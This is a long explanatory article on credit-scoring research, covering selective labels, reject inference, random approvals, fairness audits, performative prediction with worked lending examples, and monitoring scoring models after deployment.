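All these returns are counterfactual estimates. ChatGPT did not exist when people wrote these applications, so the researchers changed the words and kept the same applicants, interest rates and repayment records. In a real market, easier writing might attract different applicants, and some might let the chatbot invent facts. Investors reading different text would also have offered different interest rates, which could have changed who defaulted. Repayment is known only for the 8 percent of requests that investors funded. The researchers corrected for this selection by modeling which requests investors chose, but the correction depends on assumptions about the unrecorded reasons for those choices.

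The 23.9 percent return is also much higher than a typical Prosper investor could have expected, because it assumes a lender with a modern AI model. A simulated lender that copied past investors' choices earned 6.2 percent on the original text and 5.2 percent on the rewritten text. Cong and colleagues write that adaptation more or less restores efficiency for lenders of this kind, but after refitting, this lender's return fell further, to 2.1 percent. The recovery in the table requires a lender that learns from repayment and already knows how borrowers with rewritten applications repaid. Prosper's loans lasted up to three years, so a real lender would have to wait that long for complete results.

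## What a lender learns by approving loans at random

A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, a problem known as selective labels. Its records can therefore make a scoring model look better or worse than it is, and the lender cannot tell from them how many good borrowers it turns away. Lending to some applicants regardless of their score fills this gap. Researchers have obtained rare data of this kind from a UK lender that occasionally accepted almost everyone and an online lender in Spain that approved about 2,000 applicants without scoring them. In both cases, tests on accepted borrowers gave a misleading picture of a model's accuracy. Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid did little to improve the models.

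### A lender with three groups of applicants

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, and its model correctly predicts the default rate in each of three groups.

| Group | Applicants | Default rate | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | 3,880 |
| Medium risk | 3,000 | 8% | 240 | 2,760 |
| High risk | 3,000 | 20% | 600 | 2,400 |

If the lender accepted everyone, the AUC would be about 0.71. A randomly chosen defaulter is in a riskier group than a randomly chosen repayer 56.6 percent of the time, and they are in the same group 29.6 percent of the time. Ties count half, so

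AUC = 0.566 + ½ × 0.296 ≈ 0.71

The lender earns $150 on a loan that is repaid and loses $1,000 on a default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 13 percent and refuses the high-risk group. It now sees repayment for only 7,000 people, and the same calculation gives

AUC = 0.390 + ½ × 0.472 ≈ 0.63

The model has not changed, and its predictions are still exactly right. The AUC fell because the high-risk group contained 600 of the 960 defaulters, and the model ranked them as riskier than most repayers.

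Selective labels also prevent the lender from checking its reason for refusing the high-risk group. If only 10 percent of that group would default, the lender would be giving up an average profit of $35 on each applicant it refused, but its repayment records would not show this.

### Why other studies find that accuracy is overstated

In this example, testing the model on accepted borrowers understates its AUC. Credit-scoring researchers often warn that such a test overstates AUC, because they usually consider a model that the lender also built from accepted borrowers.

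Suppose everyone in the high-risk group has a recent court judgment for unpaid debt. The lender has refused them all, so a new model fitted to its accepted borrowers cannot estimate how a judgment relates to repayment. It scores these applicants on other facts and predicts that 5 percent will default, which places them between the low-risk and medium-risk groups.

| Prediction for the high-risk group | AUC among accepted borrowers | AUC among all applicants |
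|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 5% (wrong) | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The top row shows how the accuracy of a correct model changes when the lender measures it on a narrower group. The bottom row shows how well a model built from accepted borrowers works on everyone else. A lender that tests only on accepted borrowers gets 0.63 for both models and cannot tell them apart.

The lender could tell them apart by approving 300 of the high-risk applicants at random. About 60 would default. If the lender counted each of the 300 ten times, to represent the whole group, it would get AUCs close to those in the right-hand column.

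Some other measures look better among accepted borrowers just because fewer of them default. A rule that predicts repayment for everyone would be right for 95 percent of the accepted borrowers and 90 percent of all applicants, although it does nothing to separate those who will repay from those who will default.

### A UK lender that accepted almost everyone

Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, describe a lender that normally accepted about two-thirds of applicants but occasionally accepted nearly all of them to get complete data. The lender also recorded whom it would usually have refused, so researchers could build a model without those people's outcomes and then test it on everyone.

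Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, used 12,208 of these applications from 1997. They counted an account as bad if the lender sent it to debt recovery within 12 months, and 35 percent of the accounts were bad. To represent a much stricter lender, they used data on Scottish applicants to build a rule that accepted only the top fifth of English and Welsh applicants.

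| Model fitted on | AUC, accepted | AUC, all | Correctly classified, accepted | Correctly classified, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the lender normally accepts | 0.793 | 0.782 | 76% | 71% |
| The top fifth, under the stricter rule | 0.865 | 0.782 | 89% | 70% |

With 89 percent accuracy in the top fifth, the model did no better there than a rule predicting that everyone would repay, since 89 percent of people in that group repaid.

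Under the stricter rule, most of the 0.08 gap in AUC arose because people in the top fifth were easier to rank than applicants as a whole. A model fitted on all English and Welsh applicants had an AUC of 0.805 among those applicants, so learning from only the top fifth lowered the AUC by about 0.02. The top fifth were easier to rank possibly because applicants at the bottom were hard to tell apart, with bad rates of 47 and 55 percent in the lowest two fifths. Refusing a group can therefore raise or lower the AUC, depending on who is in the group.

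At the lender's normal cut-off, the missing data did almost no harm to the model itself. The model fitted on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.782 among all applicants, compared with 0.784 for a model fitted on everyone. *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) also found only a minimal difference in classification accuracy. Nearly 30 percent of the people this lender normally accepted turned out bad, so the model had plenty of defaults to learn from. A lender that accepts few bad risks would probably lose more accuracy by fitting its model only on accepted applicants.

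### Random approvals in Spain

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied small loans that Monedo, an online lender, made in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Monedo scored most applicants, accepting 39,579 and refusing 18,047. It approved another 1,967 at random, without scoring them, to see how applicants in general would repay. Among the borrowers accepted by score, 39 percent defaulted, meaning they were behind on payments for at least three months in a row. In the random sample, 66 percent did. These figures come from the 2024 preprint of the study, which was published in a journal in 2025.

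*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same data, shows that the usual test, on accepted borrowers, can make a model look worse than it is on one measure and better on another. The paper's basic model had an AUC of 0.730 among accepted borrowers and 0.801 in the random sample, so the usual test understated how well it ranked borrowers. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.183 among accepted borrowers and 0.209 in the random sample. A lower Brier score is better, so on this measure the usual test was too favorable.

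The 2019 paper also compared 28 versions of a model and found that their ranking on accepted borrowers did not predict their ranking on the random sample. The versions were close variants, so chance may explain some of this, but a lender choosing among them by the usual test, performance on accepted borrowers, would have done no better than picking one at random.

Tests on accepted borrowers are overoptimistic, according to the 2024 study. This is clearest in its simulations, where the lender estimated the default rate it would get by accepting the safest 20 to 40 percent of applicants. The estimate from accepted borrowers was about 1 percent, but the actual rate among new applicants was about 21 percent. The lender had accepted only 15 percent of earlier applicants, so the safest 20 to 40 percent of its borrowers were the safest 3 to 6 percent of everyone who had applied.

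The three-group lender would make the same mistake on a smaller scale. The safest half of its accepted borrowers are all low-risk, with a default rate of 3 percent. The safest half of all its applicants include 1,000 medium-risk people, which raises the rate to 4 percent.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Random approvals are expensive, so lenders have long tried to estimate the missing outcomes of refused applicants in other ways, a practice known as reject inference. The crudest method counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. At Monedo, this reduced the AUC measured on the random sample from 0.798 to 0.668.

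Another method is to fit a model to accepted borrowers, use it to label each refused applicant as good or bad, and then fit a new model to all applicants. The labels come from the old model, so they contain no new information about repayment. Crook and Banasik found that this left predictions almost unchanged and called the method "both useless and harmless".

A third method gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble refused applicants. Someone who had a one-in-four chance of acceptance counts as four people. The method cannot help the three-group lender, which accepted nobody from the high-risk group. It also fails if accepted borrowers had something in their favor that the model's data omit, such as the soft information that loan officers once gathered about mortgage applicants.

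Banasik and Crook found that, under the stricter rule in the UK data, 167 accepted applicants had to be weighted to represent all 5,157 refused ones. By their counts, about 10 percent of the 167 were bad, compared with 39 percent of the refused applicants. The weighting lowered the AUC among all applicants from 0.782 to 0.736.

Lenders can also look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia used US credit bureau records in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* and found that ignoring refused applicants significantly affected forecast accuracy. But an applicant may have repaid another loan because it was smaller or cheaper, and some refused applicants get no other loan. At Monedo, labelling refused applicants by their bureau ratings did slightly worse than ignoring them.

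Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more selective method. It sets aside the refused applicants who least resemble accepted borrowers and scores the rest with a simple logistic regression. It then labels only the applicants with the most extreme scores, marking more of them as bad than good, and fits a more complex model to the enlarged data. These steps repeat until the model stops improving.

This raised the AUC in the random sample from 0.798 to 0.817. Among the safest 20 to 40 percent of applicants, the default rate fell from 23.9 to 22.1 percent. The gains are modest, but only four of the nine methods compared did better overall than ignoring refused applicants, and this one did best. In the simulations, it worked best when it labeled less than a tenth of the refused applicants, because labeling more added too many mistakes.

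### Testing a model with uncertain outcomes

The missing outcomes matter more when a lender tests a model than when it builds one. Kozodoi and colleagues propose a method they call Bayesian evaluation, which works as follows:

1. Combine accepted borrowers, whose outcomes are known, with refused applicants from the same period, in the proportions found among all applicants.
2. Give each refused applicant a probability of default, usually from the score that led to the refusal.
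3. Draw an outcome for each of them at random. Someone with a 20 percent probability becomes a defaulter in about one draw in five.
4. Calculate the AUC, or any other measure, over everyone.
5. Repeat the draws at least 100 times and average the results, stopping when the average barely changes.

For the three-group lender, a probability of 20 percent for the high-risk group brings the AUC back to 0.71. A probability of 10 percent would instead give 0.63, and 30 percent would give 0.76. Repeating the draws averages out chance variation but cannot correct a wrong probability.

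The evaluation can be circular if the probabilities come from the model under test. The model that wrongly predicts a 5 percent default rate for the high-risk group would then appear well calibrated. The lender would expect 5.1 percent of borrowers to default if it accepted everyone, when the true rate is 9.6 percent.

The method did well at Monedo, where the random sample provided an independent check. The table shows how far each estimate typically was from the result in the random sample.

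| Measure | Accepted borrowers only | Bayesian evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.123 | 0.011 |
| Brier score | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Default rate among the safest 20 to 40 percent | 3.6 points | 1.3 points |

Another lender might not get such accurate results. In the simulations, the method cut the error in the predicted default rate from 20 to 9 percentage points. It remained better than ignoring refused applicants even when the probabilities were poor.

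The proportions in the first step may also be hard to get right. In the Monedo files, 69 percent of scored applicants were accepted. Even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been 58 percent, well below the 66 percent in the random sample. Monedo historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants, according to the study, so the files probably contain too few refused applicants. The random sample may also have come from a riskier period.

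Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender would gain $29.27 per loan by using Bayesian evaluation to choose what share of applicants to accept. They assume an average loan of $375 at 17 percent interest and a loss of half the amount owed on each default. They describe the gain as about 8 percent more profit, but it is 8 percent of the amount lent. By their formula, a loan from a group with a 22 percent default rate earns only about $16.

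The $29.27 also conflicts with the study's largest reported gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. Both figures measure profit relative to the amount lent, so a lender that accepted fewer people could do better on both and still earn less in total. The study does provide good evidence that better testing is worth more than better guesses about refused applicants, which added only $2.97 per loan.

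### An audit of a US online lender

Outside auditors face the same gap. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 three-year personal loans made through a US online platform in 2019. The platform shared all the data its model used but withheld the model's risk scores, so the researchers built their own model from the same data, with an AUC of 0.665.

That is far below the 0.85 that Albanesi and Vamossy report for a widely used credit score, but the difference is weak evidence of which model is better. Their figure covers a broad sample of Americans with credit records, while the platform had already refused many of its riskiest applicants. The two models also predict different kinds of default.

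The audit's main question was whether the platform priced loans fairly. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. The researchers' model underestimated default among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women, which suggests that the platform charged Black borrowers too little for their risk and women too much. (The platform had inferred race and gender, mainly from names, because lenders may not collect this information.)

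These results concern people who received loans. Coots and colleagues note that a lender could refuse some minority applicants at random, price loans fairly for the rest, and still pass their test. They also had data on 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including refusals, but no repayment records for them. They estimate that a model that used race and gender would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points. For refused applicants, that estimate relies on the model's predictions, which can't be checked against outcomes.

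The platform lacked repayment data on applicants who turned down its offers, as well as on those it refused. Only about 15 percent of the later applicants it approved took the loan. The researchers think that safer borrowers often found better offers elsewhere. Random approvals would give the platform repayment data on some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but not on people who turn down its offers.

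## Retraining a credit model on borrowers who react to it

A lender whose model is losing accuracy will usually refit it on recent loans. For subprime mortgages, refitting every year removed part of the error. If borrowers react to the model, each refit also changes the borrowers whose data will be used for the next one. Repeated refitting still settles on a single model if the reaction is weak enough. That model fits the borrowers it produces, but another model might have a lower error, and neither is necessarily good for borrowers. A lender that learns only from the applicants it accepts can end up with a very different model, even if no borrowers react.

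### Stable and optimal models

Write J(φ, θ) for the average error of model θ on the population that results when the lender uses model φ. A lender that refits on its latest data moves from model θₜ to

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes J(θₜ, θ)

A model θ* is stable if θ = θ* minimizes J(θ*, θ), so that refitting returns the same model. A performatively optimal model minimizes J(θ, θ), where the population changes along with the model. To find it, a lender would have to know how borrowers react to models it has never used.

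A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues (2020) shows the difference, and its numbers can also describe loans. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers have a recent missed payment. The model predicts a default rate of 50 percent plus θ for them and 50 percent minus θ for the rest. The actual rates are above and below 50 percent by 15 points plus a quarter of θ. The actual rates depend on θ because borrowers scored as riskier pay more interest.

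A model fitted before anyone reacts predicts that 65 percent of the first group will default. Once the lender uses it, 68.75 percent default. The refitted model predicts 68.75 percent, and 69.7 percent default. Further refits converge to the stable model, which predicts 70 percent.

| Model | Missed payment: predicted | Missed payment: actual | Clean record: predicted | Clean record: actual | Average squared error |
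|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| Optimal | 80% | 72.5% | 20% | 27.5% | 0.205 |

The optimal model has the lower error, although it is wrong by 7.5 points about both groups.

### How a model can lower its error by changing outcomes

The squared error for a group has two parts:

(predicted rate − actual rate)² + actual rate × (1 − actual rate)

The second part is the uncertainty that remains even if the lender knows the group's default rate exactly. It is largest when that rate is 50 percent and disappears when it is 0 or 100 percent. In the stable model, the first part is zero and the second is 0.210. The optimal model reduces the second part to 0.199, which requires increasing the first to 0.006.

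Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, prove that when predictions are partly self-fulfilling, the predictions that minimize error after deployment are too extreme and push outcomes in the same direction. In the simplest version of their model, if each extra percentage point of prediction moves the outcome's probability by half a point or more, the forecaster minimizes error by predicting 0 or 100 percent. Their examples are a drug with a placebo effect and road traffic, but the same arithmetic applies to loan default.

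A lender that tries several models in practice and keeps the one with the lowest error, or trains a model on simulated reactions, can end up with a model that misstates risk. Ordinary refitting does not look for such a model, and in the example it gets both default rates right. In most loan books fewer than half of borrowers default, so the lowest error comes from understating risk. Borrowers then pay less and fewer default, but the lender undercharges. In a group where more than half default, the lowest error comes from overstating risk, and more people default as a result. A lender or supervisor who saw only the two errors, 0.205 and 0.210, could not tell whether borrowers were better or worse off.

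Accuracy and welfare can conflict outside credit too. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* studies people who decide whether to trust a forecast of what their group will do. There, searching for stable, accurate forecasts can, with high probability, leave the group with the lowest possible welfare.

### When refitting settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. Write G(θ) for the model that the lender gets by refitting on the population θ produces. For any two models,

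distance between G(θ) and G(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and θ′

Suppose two lenders have the same kind of applicants but start with different models. If εβ/γ is 0.5, every round of refitting at least halves the difference between their models.

The first symbol, ε (epsilon), limits how far borrowers' records shift relative to a change in the weights. If a lender raises the weight on credit utilization by 0.1 and records shift by an average of 0.02 on the model's scale, then ε is at least 0.2. The second, β (beta), limits how much a change in one borrower's record can alter that record's pull on the fitted weights. The third, γ (gamma), measures how steeply the average error rises as the weights move away from their best values. The steeper the rise, the less the same pull moves the weights. A lender can increase γ by penalizing large weights, which makes refitting steadier but leaves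 the model less able to separate good borrowers from bad.

In the earlier example of a lender that repriced its loans every year, the gap shrank in this way near the lower break-even rate but grew near the higher one.

When εβ/γ is 1 or more, refitting may still settle on a stable model, but it isn't guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case where no stable model exists. In lending terms, suppose a lender offers help to a group whenever its predicted default rate is 50 percent or more, and everyone in the group defaults without help but nobody defaults with it. If the lender predicts 100 percent, it offers help and nobody defaults, so the refitted model predicts 0. The lender then offers no help, everyone defaults, and the next model predicts 100 percent again.

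Applicants just above and just below a cut-off score get different decisions, but a small change in the cut-off affects only the applicants between the old and new values. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* uses this to calculate a sensitivity for a simple lender. The sensitivity is L = λB, where λ is the change in a person's chance of default from getting a loan and B is the highest density of applicants anywhere on a 0-to-1 score scale. If a loan changes the chance of default by 10 percentage points and no hundredth of the scale contains more than 3 percent of applicants, λ is 0.1, B is at most 3, and L is at most 0.3.

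The study proves that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee, in every such market, prediction sets that are informative and achieve a chosen hit rate at the stable model. Below 1, the data needed grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so an L of 0.3 requires about twice as much data as an L of 0, and an L of 0.9 requires 100 times as much. An effect of 10 points would bring L up to 1 only if 10 percent of all applicants fell within a single hundredth of the scale, so this effect is unlikely to cause trouble on its own.

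Time is a more practical obstacle. If each refit shrinks the gap by only the guaranteed amount, removing at least nine-tenths of it takes four refits when εβ/γ is 0.5 and 22 when it is 0.9. A lender that waits two years for each round's outcomes would need 8 years in the first case and 44 in the second. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same population. A recession or a change in the law can break that assumption, and few lenders go eight years without one or the other.

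Refitting passes on sampling error as well. An unlucky sample in one round gives the lender a slightly wrong model, which changes the borrowers in the next round. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* shows that ordinary confidence regions leave out this inherited error. If a model has one weight and each refit carries over 0.9 of the previous error, then after many rounds an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval would contain the stable weight only about 61 percent of the time. If each refit carried over 0.25 of the error, the figure would be about 94 percent.

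### A simulation with three inputs that borrowers can change

Perdomo and colleagues tested refitting on 18,357 borrowers from the public Kaggle dataset, which they sampled so that about 45 percent were defaulters. The model was a logistic regression with ten inputs. Borrowers could change three inputs: credit utilization, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans. Each borrower changed each of these inputs by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk, but these changes did not affect whether anyone repaid.

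The model's weights settled within a few rounds of refitting when ε was small but did not settle when it was large. In a second version with only two inputs, both of which borrowers could change, the weights settled close to the optimal model at the smaller ε and swung back and forth at the larger one.

The guarantee covered only the smallest reactions. By the study's formulas, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so ε had to be below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met this condition. The inputs were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so at ε = 0.01 an input with a weight of 1 moves by a hundredth of a standard deviation. If utilization had that weight and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, borrowers would lower it by 0.3 points. One of the study's charts uses ε = 80, at which an input with a weight of 0.1 moves by eight standard deviations for every borrower.

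The condition is also stricter than necessary. The researchers tried a second method that moves the weights one small step per round instead of refitting completely. The weights again settled when ε was small, although none of the values tested met the condition that guarantees this for the second method.

In the simulation, every borrower shifts by the same amount, so a freely fitted intercept could absorb the whole shift, as in the simplest case that Gamba and Hennessy analyze. Exact refitting would then settle within two rounds, however large ε was, so the reported failures must come from a restriction on the intercept or from inexact fitting. The published formula penalizes all the weights alike, but the code in WhyNot, a software package that includes the simulator, leaves the intercept unpenalized. In the Kenyan experiment, by contrast, some people could change their behavior far more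 easily than others, and refitting corrects less easily for such differences.

The WhyNot code also resets borrowers to their original data before each round, so someone who closes a credit line in response to one model has it back when the next model is deployed.

### Refitting on accepted borrowers alone

The convergence result assumes that the lender sees how every applicant would repay. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove that without this information, the error from a single refit can be as large as the range of allowed models permits.

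The example has one input with two possible values. In lending terms, suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants rent and 100 own a home, and all 1,000 would repay. The model has no intercept, and its one weight can be anything from 0 to 3. With a positive weight, the model rates owners as more likely to repay than renters. With data on everyone, the best weight is 0, because any positive weight would wrongly lower the scores of the 900 renters. The model then gives everyone a 50 percent chance of repayment, which is just enough for the lender to accept them.

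If the lender starts with any positive weight, it accepts only the owners. They all repay, so refitting raises the weight to its limit of 3. The model now predicts that 95 percent of renters would default, and the lender never learns that all of them would have repaid. This error arises even if no one reacts to the model. The limit of 3 is arbitrary, and a higher one would allow an even larger error.

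The example depends on an unusually restricted model, which has no intercept. With an intercept, a model fitted to the owners alone could have predicted repayment for everyone. The example proves that there is no general guarantee, but the damage in practice may be small. At the UK lender's normal cut-off, fitting the model only on accepted applicants hardly changed its AUC.

Valdrighi and his co-authors propose a correction that assumes the worst about refused applicants, within limits. Suppose the lender knows that a refused applicant's chance of repayment is between l and u. The model's expected error on that person changes in a straight line as the chance goes from l to u, so the worst case is at one end. The researchers use a smooth formula that is always slightly above the worst case:

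error if the person defaults + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

Here Δ is the error if the person repays minus the error if the person defaults. The lender uses this formula for refused applicants and uses actual outcomes for everyone else.

For logistic regression, the distance between one corrected refit and a refit with complete data is at most

(R/γ) × share of applicants refused × average width of their intervals

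where R is the largest size of any applicant's data. Over many rounds, the distance from the stable model is eventually at most the largest one-round distance divided by 1 − εβ/γ. A strong reaction therefore magnifies the cost of missing data. At εβ/γ = 0.9, the limit is ten times the one-round error.

The lender gets the intervals by assuming that similar applicants have similar risks. Suppose accepted applicants with a certain score repay 80 percent of the time, and a difference of one unit in the data can change the chance of repayment by at most 15 percentage points. A refused applicant one unit away then has a 65 to 95 percent chance of repaying. The lender cannot learn the 15-point limit from accepted applicants alone, so the researchers also tried estimating it from a small number of random approvals.

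The test used 100,000 artificial applicants per round for 400 rounds. In the simulation, a person's score rises if they are more likely than not to repay and falls otherwise. The correction came closer to the stable model than refitting on accepted applicants did. Reusing data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as that refitting, so more data of the same kind did not help.

The researchers also ran the method with wrong values for how quickly risk can change between similar applicants. When the value was 50% too high, the distance from the stable model rose from 0.21 to 0.28. When it was 50% too low, the distance fell to 0.16, but the guarantee no longer held. The average error was 0.336 in all three cases, so the differences between the models barely affected accuracy.

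A lender can also approach a new cut-off in small steps. *Performative Risk Control* starts from a cut-off so strict that the lender loses nothing, then loosens it only as far as the following sum stays below a chosen limit:

estimated loss at the new cut-off + margin for sampling error + τ × size of the step

The last term allows for borrowers' reactions. With a limit of 5 percent, an estimated loss of 3 percent, a margin of 0.5 points and τ = 0.3, the cut-off could move by 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. The method works only if τ is larger than the true strength of the reaction, which the lender usually has to guess. To estimate the loss at the new cut-off, the lender also has to know how people between the two cut-offs would repay, but it has been refusing them loans.

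### Lending rules that lower a group's later scores

Even a perfectly accurate model can lead to lending that lowers borrowers' scores. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) analyzes one round of lending in which repayment raises a borrower's score and default lowers it. The paper's "outcome curve" shows how the change in a group's average score depends on the share of the group that the lender approves.

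Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and default subtracts 150. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of default is below 25 percent. In a group of 1,000 people, 400 have a 10 percent chance of default, 300 have a 20 percent chance and 300 have a 60 percent chance.

| The lender accepts | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| The safest 400 | +12 |
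| The safest 700 | +15 |
| Everyone | −6 |

A lender that earns $150 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default would lend only to the first 400. Requiring it to accept 70 percent of this group, perhaps to match another group's acceptance rate, would raise the average score further. Requiring it to accept everyone would lower the average, and the people with a 60 percent chance of default would lose an average of 70 points.

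Liu and colleagues tested fairness rules on FICO score data from 2003, under several assumptions about lenders' profits and score changes, and the results agreed with their theory. The model covers a single round, although a researcher could repeat it. The assumed sizes of the score increases and decreases determine where the curve peaks. If a default in the example lowered a score by 50 points instead of 150, accepting everyone would raise the average score by 22 points, and no rule would be too lenient by this measure.

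### Two mortgage lenders that compete

Most borrowers can choose between lenders, so which borrowers a lender sees also depends on its competitors' models. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) extended the theory to this case, but its convergence results require small changes in a model to have small effects. Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Performative Prediction Beyond the Insensitivity Assumption*, point out that price competition violates this condition. If two lenders charge the same rate and one cuts its rate slightly, that lender can win every borrower who qualifies.

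In their game, two mortgage lenders each choose a minimum credit score and an interest rate. Borrowers take the cheapest loan they qualify for and split evenly between the lenders if the rates are equal. Each lender is effectively choosing between a high minimum score with a low rate and a low minimum score with a high rate. The table shows one lender's profit in thousands of dollars, using invented numbers. Safe borrowers are worth 100 at the low rate and 120 at the high rate, and risky borrowers are worth 60 at the high rate.

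| This lender | Competitor is strict and cheap | Competitor is lenient and expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Strict and cheap | 50 | 100 |
| Lenient and expensive | 60 | 90 |

Each lender does best by choosing a different policy from the other. The market settles with one lender serving all the safe borrowers and the other serving the risky ones, and which lender serves which group depends on the starting point. If safe borrowers were instead worth 170 at the high rate and risky ones only 40, the lenders would do best by matching each other. Both could end up strict with low rates, leaving risky borrowers without loans, or lenient with high rates, with safe borrowers paying more.

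Wang and colleagues assume that each lender gradually shifts toward whichever option would have earned more. A later version of their paper, *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025), proves that the lenders settle from almost any starting point, although in some cases only if they adjust slowly enough. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, show that when several forecasters predict the same outcome, their forecasts can become unstable, and eventually chaotic, if they update too aggressively.

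The game's payoffs are unrealistic because they count the returned principal as profit. As a result, a lender charging 10 percent interest breaks even on borrowers with a 52 percent chance of default. If only the interest counted as a gain, the figure would be 9 percent. The general pattern doesn't depend on this, since the table above uses ordinary profits, but the study's thresholds don't show where real ones would fall.

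Competition also makes a lender's own data harder to interpret. Suppose the lenient lender's default rate rises because its competitor has started to attract the lenient lender's safest customers. This looks like an outside change to the lenient lender, but the competitor may have been responding to that lender's last price increase.

### What the simulations assume about borrowers

The main limit of these studies is that their authors decided how borrowers would react.

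| Study | How borrowers react | Whether their chance of repayment changes |
|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | Everyone shifts three inputs by the same amounts | No |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Scores rise for likely repayers and fall for others | Yes, along with the score |
| Liu and colleagues | Scores rise after repayment and fall after default | Yes, along with the score |
| Wang and colleagues | Everyone takes the cheapest loan available | No |

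None of the four allows for the possibility that a higher interest rate causes default, although this is one of the few borrower reactions that researchers have tested by experiment. They did so when the South African lender set its rates at random.

A lender could try to estimate ε from its own history by comparing the borrowers it had under two models. A recession between the two periods would make the borrowers' reaction look stronger or weaker than it was. Even without a recession, the comparison would give only a minimum for ε, because the convergence condition covers every model the lender might use, and borrowers may react more strongly to a model it has not tried.

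## How to measure a scoring model's quality after deployment

A lender that has used a scoring model for two years can calculate the model's AUC and compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Both checks cover only the people the lender accepted, at the prices and limits it gave them. The lender needs repayment data on similar people whom it treated differently, preferably by random assignment, to learn how well the model predicts for refused applicants, whether another model would do better, and whether lending by score has caused or prevented defaults.

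### Four questions about one model

| Question | Data the lender needs |
|---|---|
| Does the model predict well for current borrowers? | Scores from the day of each decision, and later repayment |
| Does it predict well for all applicants? | The same, plus repayment by a random sample of people it would refuse |
| Would a rival model predict better if the lender used it? | Repayment by comparable groups of applicants, each handled by one model only |
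| Does using the model help or harm repayment? | Repayment by comparable people whom the lender treated without regard to the score |

Scores have to date from the day of the decision because a later score already reflects the loan and the payments on it.

Back-testing a rival model on existing loans does not show how well it would perform in use, because lending with it could change the borrowers. Let J(φ, θ) be the average error of model θ among the borrowers who result when the lender uses model φ. A lender that uses φ and tests θ on its own loans measures J(φ, θ). To choose between the models, it should compare J(φ, φ) with J(θ, θ), but it cannot calculate J(θ, θ) until it has made some loans with θ.

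A model can predict poorly on a lender's existing loans and still be accurate once the lender uses it to set interest rates. In the hypothetical example with two break-even interest rates, a prediction of 41 percent default is exactly right for a lender that charges 78 percent interest. Another model's prediction of 11 percent is far too low for those loans. But if the lender used that model to set the rate, its prediction would be just as accurate, and far fewer borrowers would default.

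### What routine monitoring misses

Suppose a lender replaces model φ with model θ, and the default rate rises from 8 to 11 percent. Write R₁ and R₂ for the default rates before and after the change, with the model in parentheses. The rise has two parts:

R₂(θ) − R₁(φ) = [R₂(θ) − R₂(φ)] + [R₂(φ) − R₁(φ)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model, and the second is the effect of outside change, such as a recession. The lender sees only their sum, because nobody used the old model in the later period. The new model might have added all 3 points or none of them, or it might have added 5 while a stronger economy took away 2. Data on more loans would make the estimate of the total more precise but wouldn't separate the two effects.

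The problem remains even if the lender keeps the same model, because the model's effects can build up over several years as borrowers learn which inputs affect their scores and the lender's own loans fill their credit records. Adjusting for unemployment or house prices helps only if the lender knows how strongly each affects default. Rajan and colleagues made such an adjustment for subprime mortgages, but what remained still had several possible explanations.

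Many lenders also track the population stability index, which compares the share of people in each score band today with the share when they built the model:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

Here e is a band's expected share, a is its actual share, and the sum runs over all the bands. The lender with three groups of applicants expected 40 percent low-risk, 30 percent medium-risk and 30 percent high-risk. If the shares move to 45, 30 and 25 percent, then

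PSI = 0.05 × ln(0.45/0.40) + 0 − 0.05 × ln(0.25/0.30) ≈ 0.015

A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a serious shift, so this change would not set off an alert.

But the shift could raise defaults considerably. Of the lender's 10,000 applicants, 500 have moved from the high-risk band to the low-risk one. If they raised their scores without becoming safer and the lender accepts them, 4.9 percent of the low-risk band will default instead of 3 percent. If they became as safe as the others in that band, the rate will stay at 3 percent. The index is 0.015 in both cases. It would not reach 0.1 until about 1,240 of the 3,000 high-risk applicants had moved, and by then the low-risk band's default rate would be 7 percent if none of them had become safer.

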